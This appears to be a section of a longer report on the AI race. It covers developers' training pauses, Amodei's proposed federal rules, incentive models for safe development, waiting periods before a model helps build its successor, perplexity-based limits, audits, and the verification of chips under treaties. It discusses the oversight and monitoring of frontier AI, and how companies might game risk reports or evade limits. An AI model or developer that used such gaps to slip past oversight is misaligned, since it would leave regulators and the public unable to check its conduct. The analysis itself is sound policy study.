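The two readings agree about most of what has happened but disagree about what comes next. Suppose a developer gains 12 points a year on some index of capability, then stops for two months. If it then returns to its old pace, it will have gained 10 points a year after the stop began, which would fit an attractor. If it also makes up the lost time, it will have gained 12, which would suggest a stronger pull. If it restarts at four-fifths of its old pace, it will have gained 8, which would mean the pause had led to a lasting slowdown.

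Public scores can't show this for pauses as short as those of 2026. At 12 points a year, an 11-day pause amounts to less than half a point and a six-week pause to about 1.4 points, too little to stand out from the ordinary differences between models. OpenAI's perplexity figures might work better if the company keeps publishing them and includes unreleased models. The dates when companies start and finish their large training runs would be even more useful.

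Anthropic's decision in January will be informative only if it is uncomfortable, because starting on time would be consistent with either reading. Extending the delay after a rival had launched a clearly better model would be a greater sacrifice than any frontier developer has yet made to show restraint. If Anthropic starts in January and makes up the six weeks by testing the finished model for less time, the delay will have moved the risk from one stage to another.

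Rivals' training schedules will matter as much as Anthropic's. If Google or OpenAI postponed a large run soon after Anthropic did, without an accident of its own, that would be the first good evidence that one developer's pause can lead another to pause. If either brought a run forward, Anthropic's pause would have sped up a rival. If neither changed its plans, the companies may be reacting to each other less than both sides of this argument assume.

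Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders will be able to see whether its customers spend less while its next model is late. Demand for AI might weaken for everyone, so a drop in spending would count as a penalty for slowing down only if it were larger than any drop at its rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or near the front when they paused, and Anthropic had just raised a record sum when it announced its longest delay. A developer in fourth place, with less money and fewer customers, risks more by pausing. If such a developer pauses in 2027 and is still competing a year later, it will be much harder to argue that only leaders can slow down without dropping out of the race.

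## Proposals to change the incentives

A developer would risk less by slowing down if its rivals had to slow down too. Voluntary pauses can't guarantee that, so politicians, researchers and some developers have proposed laws and agreements. These could make speed less profitable, stop rivals from overtaking a cautious developer, help developers and countries check on each other, or reduce the number of competitors.

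Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026, published when he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next training run, has more detail and firmer limits than those of other large AI companies, according to Common Dreams (2026). Amodei outlined five principles for an American law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
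2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, to check that its safety practices work as described.
4. A much more capable new model could not help to build later ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
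5. Companies would have to improve safety and security before their models passed certain levels of capability.

The proposal is an outline that nobody has yet turned into a bill. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should set minimum standards that states could exceed, and that companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Amodei promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but doubted the promise. In a post that Common Dreams reproduced, he wrote that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's support for it is hard to reconcile with the company's *Policy on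 the AI Exponential*, which opposed overriding state laws without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Anthropic's position will be clearer once Congress has a strong bill for it to support or oppose.

### How large must a penalty be?

In the 2019 model by Han and colleagues, UNSAFE developers move 1.5 times as fast as SAFE ones, and whoever finishes first takes the prize. A regulator could slow down every UNSAFE developer, for instance by halting its work during investigations. The table shows which conduct would then spread and what each developer would earn, in units of the prize per round of work.

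| Speed of UNSAFE developers | Chance of disaster 60% | Chance of disaster 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (no penalty) | UNSAFE spreads, 0.30 each | UNSAFE spreads, 0.68 each |
| 1.3 | UNSAFE spreads, 0.26 each | UNSAFE spreads, 0.59 each |
| 0.9 | SAFE spreads, 0.50 each | SAFE spreads, 0.50 each |

The smaller penalty slows UNSAFE developers but leaves them ahead of SAFE ones, so they stay reckless. The larger penalty removes their lead, and more developers choose SAFE. The larger penalty makes developers better off if the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. At 10 per cent, it reduces their earnings by about a quarter, although it might still be worthwhile if a disaster would hurt many other people.

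Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied penalties that cautious developers impose on rivals, such as refusing to work with them or reporting their misconduct. These penalties slow down both sides. If they stop both completely, caution wins in an evenly mixed population whenever the chance of disaster is above 33 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without penalties. Penalties this strong cover the whole range of risk in which recklessness would otherwise spread against everyone's interest. If the penalty slows each side by only half a unit of speed, the threshold falls only to 71 per cent.

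Han and colleagues also modelled a system of rewards in which cautious developers speed each other up by sharing knowledge or staff. In several scenarios, rewards made development both safer and faster, without the over-regulation that penalties can cause. But a cautious developer that accepts help without giving any will overtake those that give it. A government could avoid this problem by providing the reward instead, for example by granting faster data-centre permits to developers that pass an audit.

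Current fines for frontier developers are tiny by this standard. California's 2025 law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The power to block a model, which is part of Amodei's second principle, would be a much stronger deterrent, because a two-month block would last longer than a top model typically keeps its lead.

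Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive federal regulations. This would remove the largest reward for American companies in the race, since they could not lawfully gain anything by reaching superintelligence first. It would be hard to decide when a system comes too close to the banned level, because AI already beats people at many intellectual tasks and fails at others. Officials would need a test they could apply before anyone had built the banned system. The ban also would not bind developers abroad.

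### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei's waiting period would reduce what a developer gains from finishing a model early. The developer could still earn money from a new model but would have to wait before using it to build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

Anthropic's 14-day trial is a shorter version of this rule, with an exemption for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, but Anthropic could also shorten it because the trial is voluntary.

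Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effects of a waiting period. In the model, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37.

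The rule applies to each generation of models, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. If superintelligence were three generations away and all work stopped during each 60-day wait, the total delay would be 180 days. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Neither estimate comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei has argued could greatly reduce the risk. The estimates are also less independent than they look, since both depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up research. If AI speeds up research less than they assume, as Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures suggest, the wait would cause less delay but would also be less necessary. Whatever the total delay, people would still have two or three months to find problems in a model before it helped to design its successor.

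Amodei's wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by making many small improvements. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests comparing each version of a model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up.

Under annawang's rule, a company would send an auditor a model's hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents. For a set number of days, the company could use the model only for safety testing. The auditor could later check that the model in use matched the hash, but couldn't use it to detect a model the company never reported. The exemption for safety work is another problem, because safety work can also make a model more useful to customers, for example by making it better at following instructions.

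### Limits that apply to every developer

A company that waits alone still has to worry about its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article critical of Amodei, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If the same law covered Google, Anthropic would have less to fear from waiting. In the stag hunt described earlier, such a law would make all ten developers act cautiously at once, so none would have to go first.

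OpenAI also called for common limits on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei. It wrote that people need to remain in control of the future, which it gave as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

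OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI wants developers to agree on the limits, while Amodei wants a law, but most of the details are missing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A developer that fears its rivals will cheat would therefore have little more reason to slow down than it does now.

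OpenAI suggests setting the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that better prediction drives most other advances in AI. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors see how the company was doing.

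A limit based on perplexity has some advantages over a limit on computing power. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would not account for those gains, but perplexity would reflect them if they made the model better at prediction.

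Comparing companies is harder. Computer code is often easier to predict than a novel, so a company that tests its models on code could report a lower perplexity than a rival with an equally good model. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki himself identified, although he believes developers can make their results comparable. For example, an outside laboratory could test every model on the same secret text, but companies would have to give the laboratory access to unreleased models.

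Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training, such as better reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

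### Can companies check on each other?

Even a well-designed limit needs someone to check that companies obey it. Amodei's first three principles are partly meant to provide that check, but companies could satisfy them on paper only. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but treats another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one.

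Embedded evaluators can check more than a company's paperwork, but they may become dependent on the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the voluntary version that Amodei proposed in September. Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also expected badly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company and well-paid ones to depend on people invested in its success.

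Amodei's November proposal would solve part of this problem by giving evaluators a legal right of access that a company could not end at will. It would not settle who pays them. A levy on all frontier developers, paid to a public agency that assigned the evaluators, would stop each company from choosing and paying its own. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it could also help, though it would make skilled evaluators harder to recruit.

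The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. None of these measures limits how fast a company may work, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" because it has no legal force. Its main value may be that six competitors have publicly accepted outside audits, which makes it harder for them to argue that a law requiring audits would be impossible to follow.

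### What countries can verify

Hardware is the easiest thing for countries to verify. A data centre with 100,000 advanced AI chips needs more than 100 megawatts of power and large cooling systems that satellites can see. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because a data centre used to train a new model can look the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty to limit AI training. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used chip that went on sale in 2022. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, while 100,000 would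 take about seven hours. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small groups of chips without missing a dangerous training run, unless someone found a way to link many of them together.

Better methods would gradually weaken such a cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a training run at the same limit would achieve as much after two years as a run nine times larger does today. The draft treaty therefore also bans some research, but that ban is much harder to verify because a few people can do the research on ordinary computers. Inspectors also can't be sure that nobody has kept a copy of a trained model. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task because they could count missiles.

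Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that countries could eventually use six largely independent methods to check what large numbers of chips are doing. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Combining several methods would make cheating harder, because a country would have to defeat all of them. But much of the technology still had to be built or thoroughly tested. A treaty in 2027 would have to rely more on counting chips, visiting data centres and protecting whistleblowers.

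A country that refuses to sign an agreement could gain while the others hold back. Amodei would deal with this by keeping China behind, and he supports three bills to tighten chip controls. He thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland disagrees because he thinks safety research needs many years and the American lead is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

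Lifland's plan gives up some of the lead in the hope of a much longer delay, so it depends on whether a pause would make China more willing to agree. There is little evidence either way, and talks between the two countries have not yet produced any limits on development. Verification research would help under either plan, since a country is unlikely to accept an agreement it cannot check.

### Fewer developers, or the same ones for ever?

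Another way to weaken a race is to have fewer competitors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in February 2025 that countries work together on the most advanced AI research, as they do on particle physics at the CERN laboratory. He would add a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to deal with unsafe projects, and an organisation like the United Nations to oversee the arrangement. The monitoring body would need common standards for deciding which projects were unsafe. No government has created any of these institutions, and countries that see AI as a source of military power would be reluctant to share their best research.

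Strict safety rules could also reduce the number of developers by making it too expensive for new companies to enter. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made this objection to Amodei's proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that large companies would write rules that only they can afford, shutting everyone else out. Karpf similarly complains that Amodei's proposals all give Anthropic an advantage.

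The objection is stronger for some of the five principles than for others. Large companies can spread the cost of reports and audits over far more revenue, and Anthropic already does much of this work. But the waiting period would most hurt the developer with the best unreleased model, which may well be Anthropic. The rules would also apply only to frontier models. A company that can afford to train one can probably afford an audit, and the rules would have little effect on a start-up that builds products with other companies' models.

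Having fewer developers might be safer, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. However, two or three protected companies could charge customers more and would have more influence over the officials who regulate them. A law could reduce these risks by setting its thresholds by capability rather than by company, making the tests public and letting any developer that passes them compete.

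### Who watches the regulator?

Le Pogam's larger objection is that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure. Officials with the power to stop a model might be incompetent, or might use that power to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Amodei answers that decisions to block a model should follow a defined legal process, which would make arbitrary or secret decisions harder. His proposal would also leave other checks in place, since states could pass stricter laws and injured people could still sue.

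Regulators might also make the opposite mistake and approve dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to judge a model's future dangers reliably. Companies could then continue as before with "a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. This is a serious problem for Amodei's second and fifth principles, which both depend on judging those dangers. Lifland agrees that there are many huge problems, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to balance their profits against public safety.

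The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors would have to measure how much computing power went to research, but they would not have to predict what the resulting model might do. Companies would have a new reason to describe research as work for customers, and reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart because models in training spend much of their time answering questions, as they do when serving customers. Even so, measuring computing power is easier than judging a model that outperforms its examiners at much of their work.

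### What happens when a pause ends

A pause can lead to a sudden jump in capability if companies keep buying chips while it lasts. If their computing power doubles every year and a treaty stops large training runs for two years, the first run afterwards could use four times as much computing power as the last one before the pause. There would be no intermediate models to learn from.

Methods can also keep improving while training is paused. Under annawang's proposal, companies could keep training a model during the waiting period, partly because researchers forced to stop would keep finding improvements and then apply them all at once. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay, during which other research continues, will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay may still be useful if Anthropic spends the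 time fixing security problems.

Governments could limit the jump after the two-year pause by capping chips as well as training, but that would restrict many harmless uses of AI. They could also lift the restrictions gradually. If the treaty let the largest training run double every six months after the pause, developers would take another two years to catch up with their growing supply of chips. Inspectors would see several intermediate models before the largest one, and could keep the limit from rising if one proved dangerous.
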